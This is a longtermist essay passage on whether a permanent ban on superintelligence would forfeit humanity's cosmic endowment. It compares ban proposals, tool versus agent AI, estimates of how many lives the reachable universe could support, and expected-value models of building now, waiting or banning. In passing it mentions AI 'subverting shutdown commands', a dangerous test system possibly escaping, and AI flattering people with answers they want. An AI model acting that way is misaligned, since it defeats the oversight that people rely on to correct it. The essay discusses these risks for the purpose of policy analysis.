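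Vinge described three futures that could follow. In "A Return to MADness", great powers resume a nuclear arms race, and civilization may end in an afternoon. In "The Golden Age", the population declines peacefully and everyone becomes prosperous, then the population and technology both grow slowly for thousands of years. In "The Wheel of Time", disasters repeatedly cause civilization to collapse, and survivors rebuild it. He found this last future much more plausible than the Golden Age.

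Vinge assumed that people had tried and failed to build advanced AI, whereas under a ban they would know, or strongly suspect, that they could build it. Software would also work far better than in his story. But weak demand could still stall research if a ban capped computing power, because the cap would remove the main reason to make faster chips. Keep The Future Human, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, predicts that companies would instead invest in smaller, more specialized systems, which would still need enormous numbers of chips. That seems likely as long as tools keep improving, but the industry has grown by building ever larger models.

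Vinge also gives a reason to think the growth equation is too pessimistic. He suggests that progress has been so fast that people miss more and more important insights, and that people in a slower age would have thousands of years to find them. Tool AI is well suited to searching old papers and databases for overlooked connections. Vinge also recommends research on longer life, because people who stayed young for centuries would plan for the distant future and remember the distant past. In Jones's model, longer lives would also help by keeping the population up when few children were born.

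The repeated collapses in the Wheel of Time scenario would be a serious setback only if they destroyed what people had learned or came too early. Vinge says even fairly slow ships could reach the stars over tens of thousands of years, though he offers no design for them. He also says 1980s technology would be enough to keep settlements in touch by radio.

### What AI contributes in 2026

AI can already do a good deal of research work. Radar Digital reported in December 2026 that a team of AI agents at Google DeepMind had proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about number theory from the 1980s. The mathematician Carlo Pagano helped choose the direction, and the agents did much of the reasoning. Someone who wanted such work to remain legal under a ban could fairly call the agents tools.

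AI worked more independently in software verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how the company's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. The task had clear limits, and a proof checker could catch false steps without a person reading every line.

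Robots are less advanced. According to *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), a humanoid robot running Google DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. It moved by itself, but people had chosen the task and prepared the setting. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested whether general language models could control a simulated humanoid. The best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. A 96% success rate is too low for a factory that must run without human help. If a job took 100 steps in a row at that rate and the robot could not retry any, it would finish the job less than 2% of the time.

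These results suggest that AI could take over much of the intellectual work in a starship program well before it could take over construction. However, a ban based on breadth of ability might prohibit the best systems of 2026, because they are general models. One that writes proofs can usually also write engineering software and discuss treaties.

### Where the law would draw the line

The most prominent proposal for a permanent ban is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, the bill would ban superintelligence permanently, pause other advanced AI until a regulator had set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements. The bill has little chance of passing the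 present Congress, but its wording shows that the effect of a ban depends heavily on how superintelligence is defined.

Sanders and Casar's official summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, including any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Cappelletti (2026), in the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes the threshold as exceeding human ability. The difference could be decisive for interstellar settlement, because a probe controller as capable as a human engineering team would be banned under the first definition but allowed under the second.

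The summary also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. This part of the definition does not require a broad range of abilities, so it could apply to fairly specialized AI. For instance, a program that ran a Dyson swarm and its launching lasers might have the means to threaten everyone on Earth, even if its expertise were limited to power stations.

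The bill also covers AI short of superintelligence if it has traits that the bill's supporters regard as precursors. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* quotes a statement from Sanders' office that includes systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban. If so, the law could remove tools that researchers have now, and technology would have to advance without them.

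Aguirre's Keep The Future Human would instead forbid AI that combines high autonomy, generality and capability. Systems with only one of these properties cause little concern, and those with two need major safeguards. People could keep passive "oracles" that answer questions, narrow systems that outperform humans, and general systems at human level. They could also combine many limited components into a general and capable system, if they can monitor how the parts work together.

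For systems that act by themselves, Aguirre wants a numerical guarantee, such as the probability that an off switch will fail, and a reason to believe it. Mathematical proofs could provide such guarantees for programs, but proofs would be harder to obtain for a large neural network.

The next table compares how the two proposals would probably treat machines that an interstellar program might want. Its first column of verdicts is based on the "match or exceed" wording.

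| System | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Keep The Future Human |
|---|---|---|
| Program that designs only engines | Legal | Legal |
| Probe controller that follows stored procedures | Legal | Legal, with limits on what it can do |
| Question-answerer as good as the best scientists in most fields | Banned | Legal, with major safeguards |
| Many limited tools that together cover most of engineering | Possibly banned, if they count as one system | Legal, if people stay in control |
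| Controller that can solve problems as well as a human engineering team | Banned | Probably banned |

Both proposals would leave people with useful tools but would probably forbid the most convenient kind of probe controller. They differ most over powerful AI that gives advice but takes no action. Aguirre argues that such AI could provide nearly everything people want from the technology. He writes that people don't need an AI nuclear physicist to do better nuclear physics, because they already have human physicists who could use better tools.

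A starship is a harder case than nuclear physics because its design draws on so many fields. Someone must combine propulsion, chip-making, medicine and the chemistry of closed ecosystems, and notice when a change in one causes problems in another. An AI that could do all this would match human performance across a broad range of domains. Twenty separate programs, each expert in one field, would be easier to keep legal, but people would have to carry results between them and resolve the conflicts. That human work would be the weakest part of the process, and tools that took over more of it would come closer to what the ban forbids.

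### Whether strong tools stay tools

The independent writer Gwern Branwen (2016) argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will keep turning tools into agents because agents perform better. Part of the reason is economic. A program that recommends a trade and waits for approval will lose money to one that trades immediately, and an adviser that needs a person to check every step can't work much faster than that person.

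Gwern's other reason is that an AI that can choose its own actions learns more from the same resources than a system that waits for people to supply questions, because it can decide which data to study, which calculations are worth the time and which experiment to run next. This would apply to designing a rocket engine as much as to trading. An agent that could order a new test as soon as the last one failed would find a good design sooner than a tool whose users met once a week to choose the next test.

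Recent experience supports Gwern's argument. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, but within six months they had handed over much of its direction. A worldwide ban would weaken the commercial pressure to build agents, since no competitor could legally gain by building one that was forbidden. But it would not remove agents' advantage in learning, so the temptation to build them would last as long as the ban.

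Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argues instead in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people can get very broad capabilities from a large collection of AI services that each perform a bounded task and then stop. One might translate documents, another might design circuits, and others might test the circuits or train new services when people need them. Even research on AI is a set of such tasks. No single machine has to pursue a long-term goal, because people can decide which services to combine and for what purpose.

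On this view, strong tools can remain tools, and a starship program could resemble a very large engineering company with AI in most of its departments. But Drexler expects the services as a whole to reach a superintelligent level. He argues that superintelligent capability does not require a unified agent, not that humans could settle the stars without such capability. A ban based on what a combined system can do would still apply to his services. His argument helps most under a proposal like Aguirre's, which permits such combinations if people stay in control.

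More recently, researchers have tried to build an adviser with no goals at all. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. The first forms theories to explain data, and the second uses them to answer questions, reporting how probable each answer is instead of acting on it. Bengio and colleagues would use it to speed up science and to judge whether the actions of other AI systems are too dangerous to allow.

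A working Scientist AI would be close to ideal for a patient civilization. Engineers could ask it why a test engine failed or which of ten experiments would be most informative. This would recover part of the advantage that Gwern attributes to agents, though people would still run the experiments. However, the system would match or exceed human scientists in many fields, so a ban with the "match or exceed" wording would cover it even though it never acted. Someone could also turn it into an agent with a short program that repeatedly queries it for the action that would best achieve a goal and carries out the answer. A government that allowed such systems would have to control who could use them and what the systems could be connected to.

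Gwern's argument is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that a ban would hold than to doubt that people could invent starships under one. Agents would work faster than tools, but slower progress would not make the engineering problems unsolvable.

### How far slow progress could go

Starting late would put so few galaxies out of reach that a civilization could do research very slowly and lose little, provided it survived the wait. In 10,000 years, a constant population with no better tools would make as much progress as 190 years of growth at 1% a year. That is close to the 200 years of growth that Zubrin thought interstellar flight required. If tools did 95% of the research tasks people do now, the same progress would take about 140 years with the tools all available from the start, and much longer if they arrived gradually.

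These comparisons are loose. Zubrin was thinking of total energy use, which also depends on population, while *A* measures average productivity across the economy. A civilization could become seven times as productive without ever building a fusion rocket, or it could build one early by putting most of its effort into it. Still, technology can change a lot in 190 years. In the 1830s, railways were new, and nobody had flown an airplane or split an atom.

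Physical limits also reduce the advantage of growing fast. *The future of growth* (Vinding 2017) cites the physicist Tom Murphy's calculation that if energy use kept growing by 2.3% a year, humanity would need the Sun's entire output within 1,350 years. Any civilization, with or without superintelligence, must then stop growing at that rate, at least until it reaches other stars. At a tenth of that rate, humans would reach the same limit after 13,500 years, and less than three millionths of the reachable galaxies would have moved out of reach by then.

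Waiting helps far less if the population is shrinking. If it shrank by 1% a year and tools did not improve, about 90% of all the progress people would ever make would come in the first 200 years. Each century would also leave fewer people to build the ships. Such a civilization would have to raise its birth rate, extend lifespans or hand much more of its research to tools while it still had enough people to do so.

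## How much of the value human settlers would realize

People with tool AI might settle every galaxy within reach and still use very little of the matter and energy there. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom makes three estimates of how many human lives the cosmic endowment could support. The highest is 10²³ times the lowest, though all three count people of ordinary human ability.

### From planets to computers

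Bostrom sets out the steps in *How big is the cosmic endowment*. He starts with about 10²⁰ stars, roughly the number that ships traveling at 99% of light speed could reach. He supposes that one star in ten has a planet that is habitable or could become so, and that a billion people live there for a billion years. If a life lasts a century, that is ten million lifetimes in succession, and the total is

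10²⁰ × 0.1 × 10⁹ × 10⁷ = 10³⁵ lives.

For settlers in O'Neill cylinders, Bostrom puts the total at perhaps 10⁴³. He doesn't break this figure down, but for the same stars and the same billion years it implies

10⁴³ ÷ (10²⁰ × 10⁷) = 10¹⁶ people around each star.

The Dyson swarm of habitats described earlier would have room for the same number.

The third estimate replaces habitats with computers. A star like the Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a minimum known as the Landauer limit. A computer that captured all the star's light and worked close to this limit could perform about 10⁴⁷ operations per second. Bostrom assumes that a typical star shines for 10¹⁸ seconds, so the whole endowment yields

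10²⁰ × 10⁴⁷ × 10¹⁸ = 10⁸⁵ operations.

He allows 10¹⁸ operations per second for an emulated human brain. A hundred years of experience then takes roughly 10²⁷ operations, so the available computation would support 10⁵⁸ lives. He considers this a lower bound, because a civilization could wait for the universe to cool and use less energy per operation, or use computers that avoid erasing bits.

If value is proportional to the number of lives, biological humans in habitats around all 10²⁰ reachable stars would realize one part in 10¹⁵ of the digital maximum, and humans on planets would realize one part in 10²³. Digital settlements around 100,000 stars would contain as many lives as all of those habitats.

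### How firm the gap is

Bostrom's comparison somewhat favors digital minds because it gives them about 30 billion years of starlight and biological humans only one billion. A fairer comparison would multiply the biological totals by about thirty.

Bostrom's digital total also depends on how much computing a mind needs. *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* (2020) puts reasonable estimates for the human brain at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, which would allow at least a hundred times as many minds. Yudkowsky uses a rougher figure of 10⁴² operations per second for each star and gets a minimum of 10⁵⁴ years of life, or 10⁵² lives of a century each. That is a million times fewer lives than Bostrom's digital total, but a billion times more than Bostrom's estimate for habitats.

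The most useful independent check is *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021), which gives a much higher estimate for biological humans. It estimates that the solar system could support 2 × 10¹⁹ people, because the Sun's output is about two billion times the sunlight that reaches Earth, and Earth can support at least 11 billion people. Each person would have 20 megawatts of sunlight, but material would be scarcer. Dividing an Earth's mass among them would give each person 300 tonnes for housing, farmland and shielding.

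Newberry assumes that each digital mind needs 20 watts, like a human brain, and that only 1% of the Sun's output is available. The solar system could then run about 10²³ digital minds, several thousand times the number of biological humans it could support. Bostrom's figure of 10⁴⁷ operations per second would be enough to run 10²⁹ minds, using 0.004 watts each.

Newberry estimates that the reachable universe could support 10⁴⁵ biological lives or 10⁵⁴ digital ones, a billion times as many. However, the biological total seems to contain an arithmetic error. Newberry multiplies the solar system's population of 2 × 10¹⁹ by the Milky Way's 10¹¹ stars and gets 10²⁵ people, but the product is 2 × 10³⁰. Correcting this raises the biological total to about 10⁵⁰, so biological settlers would realize one ten-thousandth of the digital maximum.

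So human settlers could realize between one part in 10¹⁵ and one part in 10,000 of the value, depending mostly on how tightly they pack their habitats and how close their computers come to the Landauer limit. Someone who measures value by adding up lives would see even the higher figure as a very large loss.

### Whether a ban would rule out digital minds

Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ lives are all those of emulated humans who live and interact in virtual worlds, so a civilization could in principle reach that number without building a mind smarter than a person. The loss from a ban on superintelligence, measured in these lives, therefore depends on whether the ban permits emulation.

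A law against AI that "matches" human performance, as in Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, would presumably cover an emulated engineer, if an emulation counts as AI at all, while a law against exceeding human performance would allow a single emulation running at ordinary speed. Lawmakers could cap the speed of faster emulations, and this would barely reduce the number of lives that could be lived. A century of experience takes 10²⁷ operations whether it passes in a week or in a hundred years, so the same computing power could run more minds at once if each ran more slowly.

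A limit on how many digital people may work together would be much harder to reconcile with using the endowment fully. A star that powers 10²⁹ minds would have more researchers than any government could supervise, and some of them would know how to build a superintelligence. People determined to keep the ban on superintelligence forever might prefer to forbid emulation altogether, even if digital people were not themselves superintelligent. That would give up nearly all the lives in Bostrom's estimate.

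Emulation also has to be possible without superintelligence. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people can eventually reproduce any natural process. That would cover an artificial brain, but not computers thousands of times more energy-efficient than a brain, since none exist in nature. If human engineers only matched the brain's 20 watts, they could still run about 10²⁵ minds on all the light of a star like the Sun, a billion times as many as in Bostrom's habitats.

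### Whether digital minds have welfare

A computer that behaves exactly like a person might feel nothing. Some philosophers think consciousness depends only on the pattern of computation, while others think it requires living tissue, and no experiment has settled which view is right. Newberry treats digital persons as less likely than artificial general intelligence because a machine could have every human ability without being a person in the moral sense.

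If digital minds have no welfare, the 10⁵⁸ digital lives would add no value, and biological people in habitats would realize all the possible value. A superintelligence that filled the galaxies with emulations would then create nothing of value, and a ban that prevented this would preserve nearly all the value of the cosmic endowment.

Doubt about whether emulations have welfare makes little difference, though, to someone who maximizes the expected number of lives. A 10% chance that they do still gives an expected total of 10⁵⁷ lives, and the chance would have to fall below one in 10¹⁵ before habitats gave a higher total. Many people will distrust any method that lets a one-in-a-trillion possibility determine how we use the universe.

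A civilization unsure whether digital minds matter could divide the stars between them and biological humans. Giving digital minds 1% of the stars would lose only 1% of the biological lives, and it would gain 10⁵⁶ digital lives if those minds turned out to matter. A ban on emulation would rule out this compromise.

Measuring the endowment in human lives may be a mistake. A reader commenting on *How big is the cosmic endowment* points out that digital beings might be practically immortal, easy to copy and capable of much greater pleasure than people, or might form swarms in which no individual has a clear identity. It isn't obvious how many human lives such a swarm would be worth. The size of the resources is far better established than the exact number of lives they could support.

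### How value grows with numbers

So far, a universe with ten times as many happy people has counted as ten times as good. If value instead levels off as population grows, human settlers would realize a very different share of it. The table compares five futures under three rules for how value depends on population, taking Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ lives as the maximum and assuming all lives are equally good.

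The proportional rule sets value equal to the number of future lives, *N*. The logarithmic rule sets it to log₁₀(1 + *N*/10¹¹), where 10¹¹ is roughly the number of people who have ever lived. Once *N* is far above 10¹¹, each tenfold increase adds nearly the same amount. The bounded rule sets value to tanh(*N*/10¹⁸), which rises almost in proportion to *N* at first and then levels off at 1.

| Future | Lives | Proportional | Logarithmic | Bounded |
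|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 billion people on Earth for a million years | 10¹⁴ | 1 part in 10⁴⁴ | 6% | 0.01% |
| 100 billion people for a billion years | 10¹⁸ | 1 part in 10⁴⁰ | 15% | 76% |
| Biological humans on planets | 10³⁵ | 1 part in 10²³ | 51% | Practically 100% |
| Biological humans in habitats | 10⁴³ | 1 part in 10¹⁵ | 68% | Practically 100% |
| Digital minds | 10⁵⁸ | 100% | 100% | 100% |

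The population in the second row comes from Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi. They describe a "Common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy and free, with no more war or environmental destruction. By their own common-sense intuitions, they say, it would not be worth trading a guarantee of this future for a 0.1% chance of a better one, however good, and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. Someone who shares that intuition cannot hold that value is proportional to the number of lives, since the digital future has 10⁴⁰ times as many.

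The bounded column depends heavily on where the limit lies. The table sets it so that a billion years of Common-sense utopia achieves most of the possible value. If the scale were 10⁵⁰ lives instead of 10¹⁸, biological humans in habitats would realize only one part in ten million. MacAskill and Assadi note that the limit supports the usual longtermist priorities only if it falls within a fairly narrow range. It must be low enough for most surviving civilizations to come close to it, and high enough that the world isn't close to it already.

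Another problem with both leveling-off rules is that their results depend on how many people live elsewhere. Suppose that alien civilizations contain 10⁶⁰ happy lives. Under the logarithmic rule, whatever humanity adds is a small change to an enormous total, so its value is nearly proportional to the number of lives added. Biological humans on planets would add about one part in 10²³ of the value that digital minds would add, just as in the proportional column. The 51% in the table therefore holds only if humanity is nearly alone or if distant strangers don't count. It seems odd that the case for digital settlement should depend on what happens in galaxies nobody will ever visit.

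A bounded view makes human settlement look nearly perfect, but it also gives people a strong reason to fear settlement by anyone, because the possible suffering could far outweigh the good. Doubling the size of a hellish future does seem to make it about twice as bad, so MacAskill and Assadi think badness has no lower limit even if goodness has an upper one. With roughly 10²² star systems, the worst possible future would then be at least 10²² times as bad as Common-sense utopia is good. Humanity's survival would be bad in expectation if the chance of such a future were more than one in 10²².

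### Why good futures may still fall far short

A future can fall short of its potential for reasons other than numbers. *Convergence and Compromise* is the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), in which MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that, without serious, coordinated efforts to bring about the best future, only a narrow range of likely futures would capture most of the achievable value. A society could be rich, peaceful and popular with its citizens and still get something important wrong, such as the treatment of digital minds.

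*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* describes the essay's model as a product of several factors, each between zero and one. If there are ten factors and a society gets each of them 80% right, it achieves 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the possible value. One very low factor makes the total very low, whatever the others are. Under the proportional rule, a civilization of biological humans in habitats has a factor of one in 10¹⁵ for population size alone, so it could not achieve more than that fraction of the possible value, however wise or kind it was.

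The same critic objects that a product of positive factors can't represent futures that are worse than nothing. Moorhouse replied to a similar objection in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that *Better Futures* left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they were unlikely or unimportant. He also warned that a low score doesn't have to mean a barren world, since everyone in a future with 0.001% of the possible value might have a far better life than anyone has today.

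Even if very few possible futures are among the best, such a future could still be likely if people aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet airplanes are common because engineers aimed at flight. *Convergence and Compromise* mentions an estimate that, if humanity survives, the future will on average be worth 5% to 10% of the best feasible one. This estimate is based on judgment rather than measurement, and if the proportional rule were correct, it would be far too high for a civilization that excluded digital minds.

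MacAskill and Assadi argue that a future need not be either nearly perfect or nearly worthless. They object to Bostrom's suggestion that sufficiently good civilizations might all drift toward the best outcome, because a dictator who never aged could learn what was good and not care, or avoid learning it. They are undecided about whether the best use of resources might be more than a thousand times better than typical uses. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, which suggests that some experiences are enormously better than others. But our senses mostly respond to the logarithm of a stimulus, and there is some evidence that pleasure does too.

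The most persuasive reason given for expecting intermediate outcomes is that different groups may control different parts of space. If 30% of the stars went to people who used them as well as possible and the rest went to people who produced little of value, the future would be worth about 30% of the maximum.

Dividing the stars could also satisfy people who disagree about value. Suppose one group values biological humans in habitats on the logarithmic rule, while another wants as many digital minds as possible. If the first group took 1% of the stars, its score would fall only from 68% to 64%, and the second would get 99% of what it wanted. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) makes the general point that a very rich civilization can almost fully satisfy values with diminishing returns using a small fraction of its income.

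Because intermediate futures are possible, preventing a catastrophe can also lower the expected value of the future. In one of MacAskill and Assadi's examples, a world government would remove a 1% risk of extinction but permanently make civilization 5% less valuable. The expected value would be 95% of what it could be with the world government, compared with 99% (0.99 × 100%) without it. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) simplifies this reasoning by multiplying the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century by the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. A ban on superintelligence could raise the first number and lower the second.

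### Whether superintelligent advice would help

The best use of the endowment depends on questions people have argued about for centuries, such as what makes a life good and which beings can suffer. A superintelligence might answer them better than any human philosopher. MacAskill and Assadi list AI that can make new ethical arguments among the possible ways to improve the decisions that will shape the far future.

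It is uncertain whether AI would be good at this. Moorhouse sees no strong reason why a machine couldn't reason about morality as people do, but he thinks it might learn to tell people what they want to hear, because there is no agreed set of right answers to train it on. One participant in a discussion with Moorhouse expects AI to lag in philosophy for the same reason, and fears that persuasive but mistaken machines could set the subject back. Another replied that philosophy requires only thought, so AI should speed it up more than it speeds up laboratory science. AI's recent successes in mathematics don't settle the question, because a computer can't check a theory of value the way it can check a proof.

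Good advice also helps only people who want to follow it. Some people with vast fortunes might collect star systems as a hobby or cover planets with temples to their god. They would be exceptions to the hopeful argument, considered by MacAskill and Assadi, that the very rich will run out of selfish uses for their wealth and spend the rest on doing good. Advice could correct a believer's mistake about what is good, but it wouldn't sway a collector who didn't care. MacAskill expects that reaching a near-best future would require people to try very hard to find out what is morally best, even if the answer seems strange.

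Advanced AI could also lock in bad decisions about how to use space, because the first people to control it might divide space up within decades, before anyone had thought carefully about what to do with it. A ban would make this less likely. It would also give people thousands of years to argue about ethics before the first launch, and the delay would put only a tiny share of the galaxies out of reach.

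But time might not produce agreement, and people who had forbidden digital minds for thousands of years could come to see the ban as part of their morality. Tool AI could help by finding inconsistencies in their reasoning and predicting the effects of their policies, without having the power to act. For a civilization that valued lives in proportion to their number, the most important question to settle would be whether to allow emulation.

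## What follows for a longtermist judging a permanent ban

A longtermist can compare a permanent ban with building superintelligence now by estimating three numbers. Let *s* be the chance that a civilization under the ban survives and settles widely, *f* the share of the possible value that it then realizes, and *p* the chance that building superintelligence now destroys the future. If a future with a well-behaved superintelligence counts as 1 and a destroyed future as 0, the ban is worth *s* × *f* and building now is worth 1 − *p*. The ban is better if

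*s* × *f* > 1 − *p*.

### A permanent ban or building now

The ban forfeits almost everything only if *s* × *f* is near zero. If *s* is 0.5 and *f* is 0.2, the ban is worth 0.1. Building now is worth eight times as much (0.8) if *p* is 0.2, but only half as much (0.05) if *p* is 0.95. Someone more hopeful about human settlers might put *s* at 0.6 and *f* at 0.9. The ban is then worth 0.54, which is more than building is worth even if *p* is 0.5.

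People can disagree about *f* far more than about *s*. If value is proportional to the number of lives and the ban rules out digital minds, *f* could be as low as one in 10¹⁵. Someone who accepts both assumptions should prefer building now to a permanent ban even if building has a 99.9% chance of destroying the future. If the ban allows emulated humans, or if value levels off once a modest number of people have lived good lives, *f* could be close to 1.

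*f* is measured relative to what a civilization with superintelligence would achieve, not relative to the best possible future. If that civilization would on average realize 5% of the value of the best possible future and human settlers would realize 1%, *f* is 0.2.

A ban meant to be permanent might not last, and whether this is bad depends on the same numbers. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the ban fails before any other catastrophe, and that building superintelligence by then carries a 50% risk. A ban that would have been worth 0.1 is now worth

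0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22.

So a longtermist who expects little from human settlers should be glad that the ban might fail. For someone who values a lasting ban at 0.54, the chance of failure lowers the ban's value to 0.53.

### Waiting and then building

Humanity could also wait until superintelligence is safer and then build it. Suppose it waits for a century, during which other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of destroying civilization each year. This is close to Ord's estimate for all risks except AI. If safety research cuts *p* from 0.2 to 0.05 in that time, waiting is worth

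0.999¹⁰⁰ × 0.95 ≈ 0.86,

compared with 0.8 for building now. The galaxies that move out of reach in a century are too few to change this figure.

The benefit of waiting comes entirely from the fall in *p*. If people learned nothing from a century of research, waiting would be worth 0.72. To break even, the research has to bring the risk below about 12%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models a single AI laboratory over months instead of centuries, similarly finds that "a pause that teaches nothing only adds exposure". The one exception in its model is an early enough pause during which computing power keeps growing. The laboratory then catches up quickly afterward and spends less time at each dangerous level of capability, which can reduce risk even if nobody learns anything, unless faster progress is itself much more dangerous.

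The table compares the three choices under different assumptions. Each wait lasts a century, with the same 0.1% yearly risk from other dangers.

| Value of permanent ban (*s* × *f*) | AI risk now, and after a century | Build now | Ban forever | Wait, then build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20%, falling to 5% | 0.80 | 0.10 | **0.86** |
| 0.1 | 95%, falling to 50% | 0.05 | 0.10 | **0.45** |
| 0.54 | 50%, falling to 10% | 0.50 | 0.54 | **0.81** |
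| 0.54 | 95%, falling to 90% | 0.05 | **0.54** | 0.09 |

A longtermist can therefore consistently reject both a rush to superintelligence and a permanent ban. Waiting a century loses almost none of the cosmic endowment and may remove most of the danger, while a permanent ban gives up whatever human settlers cannot achieve without superintelligence. The permanent ban does best in the last row because superintelligence stays very dangerous and humans would do well without it. Even there, people who had planned only to wait could see after a century that the risk was 90% and keep the ban. A longtermist therefore needs some reason to distrust that later decision to prefer a ban that nobody can lift.

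### Why people alive today might want to hurry

Bostrom examines a similar choice in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* but considers only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves the impersonal view for later work, so his conclusions do not settle what a longtermist should think.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone, it lengthens the average life when

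(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Let *p*₀ be the risk today, *r* the rate at which it falls, *m*₀ the yearly death rate before the launch and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one. The delay that maximizes life expectancy is

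(1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. People now die at a rate of about 2.5% a year on his assumptions, so waiting is expensive for them. A longtermist can use the same formula by replacing the death rate with the yearly risk that civilization is destroyed. With that risk at 0.1% before the launch and zero afterward, the best delays are much longer. In the table, a yearly fall of 1.4% is the rate that takes the risk from 20% to 5% in a century.

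| AI risk now | Yearly fall in that risk | Best delay for people alive today | Best delay for a longtermist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 20% | 1.4% | None | About 80 years |
| 95% | 10% | 15 years | 44 years |
| 95% | 1.4% | 30 years | About 190 years |

All of these delays are finite because this version of the formula assigns no value to a future without superintelligence. A longtermist who thinks human settlers would do well should wait even longer if the risk remains high.

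Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after the first fully capable systems exist, when researchers can test them directly, and to slow down within a few years. He therefore favors moving quickly to that point and then pausing briefly before full deployment. This matters to a longtermist because a ban that keeps such systems from existing also keeps researchers from studying them, so a century under it might reduce the risk by less than a few years of careful testing would. However, a system dangerous enough to be worth testing might escape, or its owners might not stop to test it.

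### What advocates of a prohibition ask for

Most prominent calls for a prohibition describe some way for it to end. In October 2025, a group of scientists and public figures called for a halt to superintelligence, as reported in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for the prohibition to last until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. The statement had more than 71,000 signatures by July 2026.

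Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Other signatories seem content never to build superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin 2026), the institute's press release, quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari calling it "completely unnecessary". Because they agree about the next few years, people can sign the same statement even when their hopes for the distant future differ this much.

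Yudkowsky and Soares do not want a permanent ban, though they can sound as if they do because their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they write that they would consider it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created minds smarter than its own, and they reject the idea that the only choice is between building them now and never building them. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* quotes a similar passage from a 2024 report by their organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and complains that the book does not make clear their aim of eventually creating such minds.

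Yudkowsky and Soares hope that smarter people could make superintelligence safe. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an article on the book's website, they suggest enhancing researchers until they are one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or John von Neumann. Such people might recognize that their ideas were wrong before a failed experiment killed everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the work to take many of these researchers years or decades, and are very uncertain that the plan would succeed. They present it as the most promising of several options.

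*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* gives uploading as an example of enhancement. A ban that outlawed emulated humans would therefore close off one possible route to safe superintelligence.

In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that 80 years "might well be enough". At a 0.1% yearly risk from other dangers, civilization has a 92% chance of surviving that long. For someone who puts *p* at 95%, waiting would be better than building now even if the AI risk fell only to 94%. Waiting would also be better than a permanent ban worth 0.1 if the AI risk fell below about 89%. Their pessimism about AI is therefore a very strong reason to delay building it, but is not by itself a reason for a permanent ban.

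MIRI's governance researchers make a more detailed proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computing power used to train AI, monitors AI chips and restricts research toward superintelligence. People could keep using AI that is safe today. The halt would last until researchers solved the critical problems of controlling superintelligence, which could take decades.

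Some people do want a ban with no planned end, such as the one in Sanders and Casar's bill. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites a 2023 work by Aguirre for the view that humanity should never develop AI beyond certain levels, though Aguirre's later *Keep The Future Human* does not propose a permanent halt. In most of the proposals Finke reviews, the halt would eventually end, because a broad halt would also give up AI's benefits.

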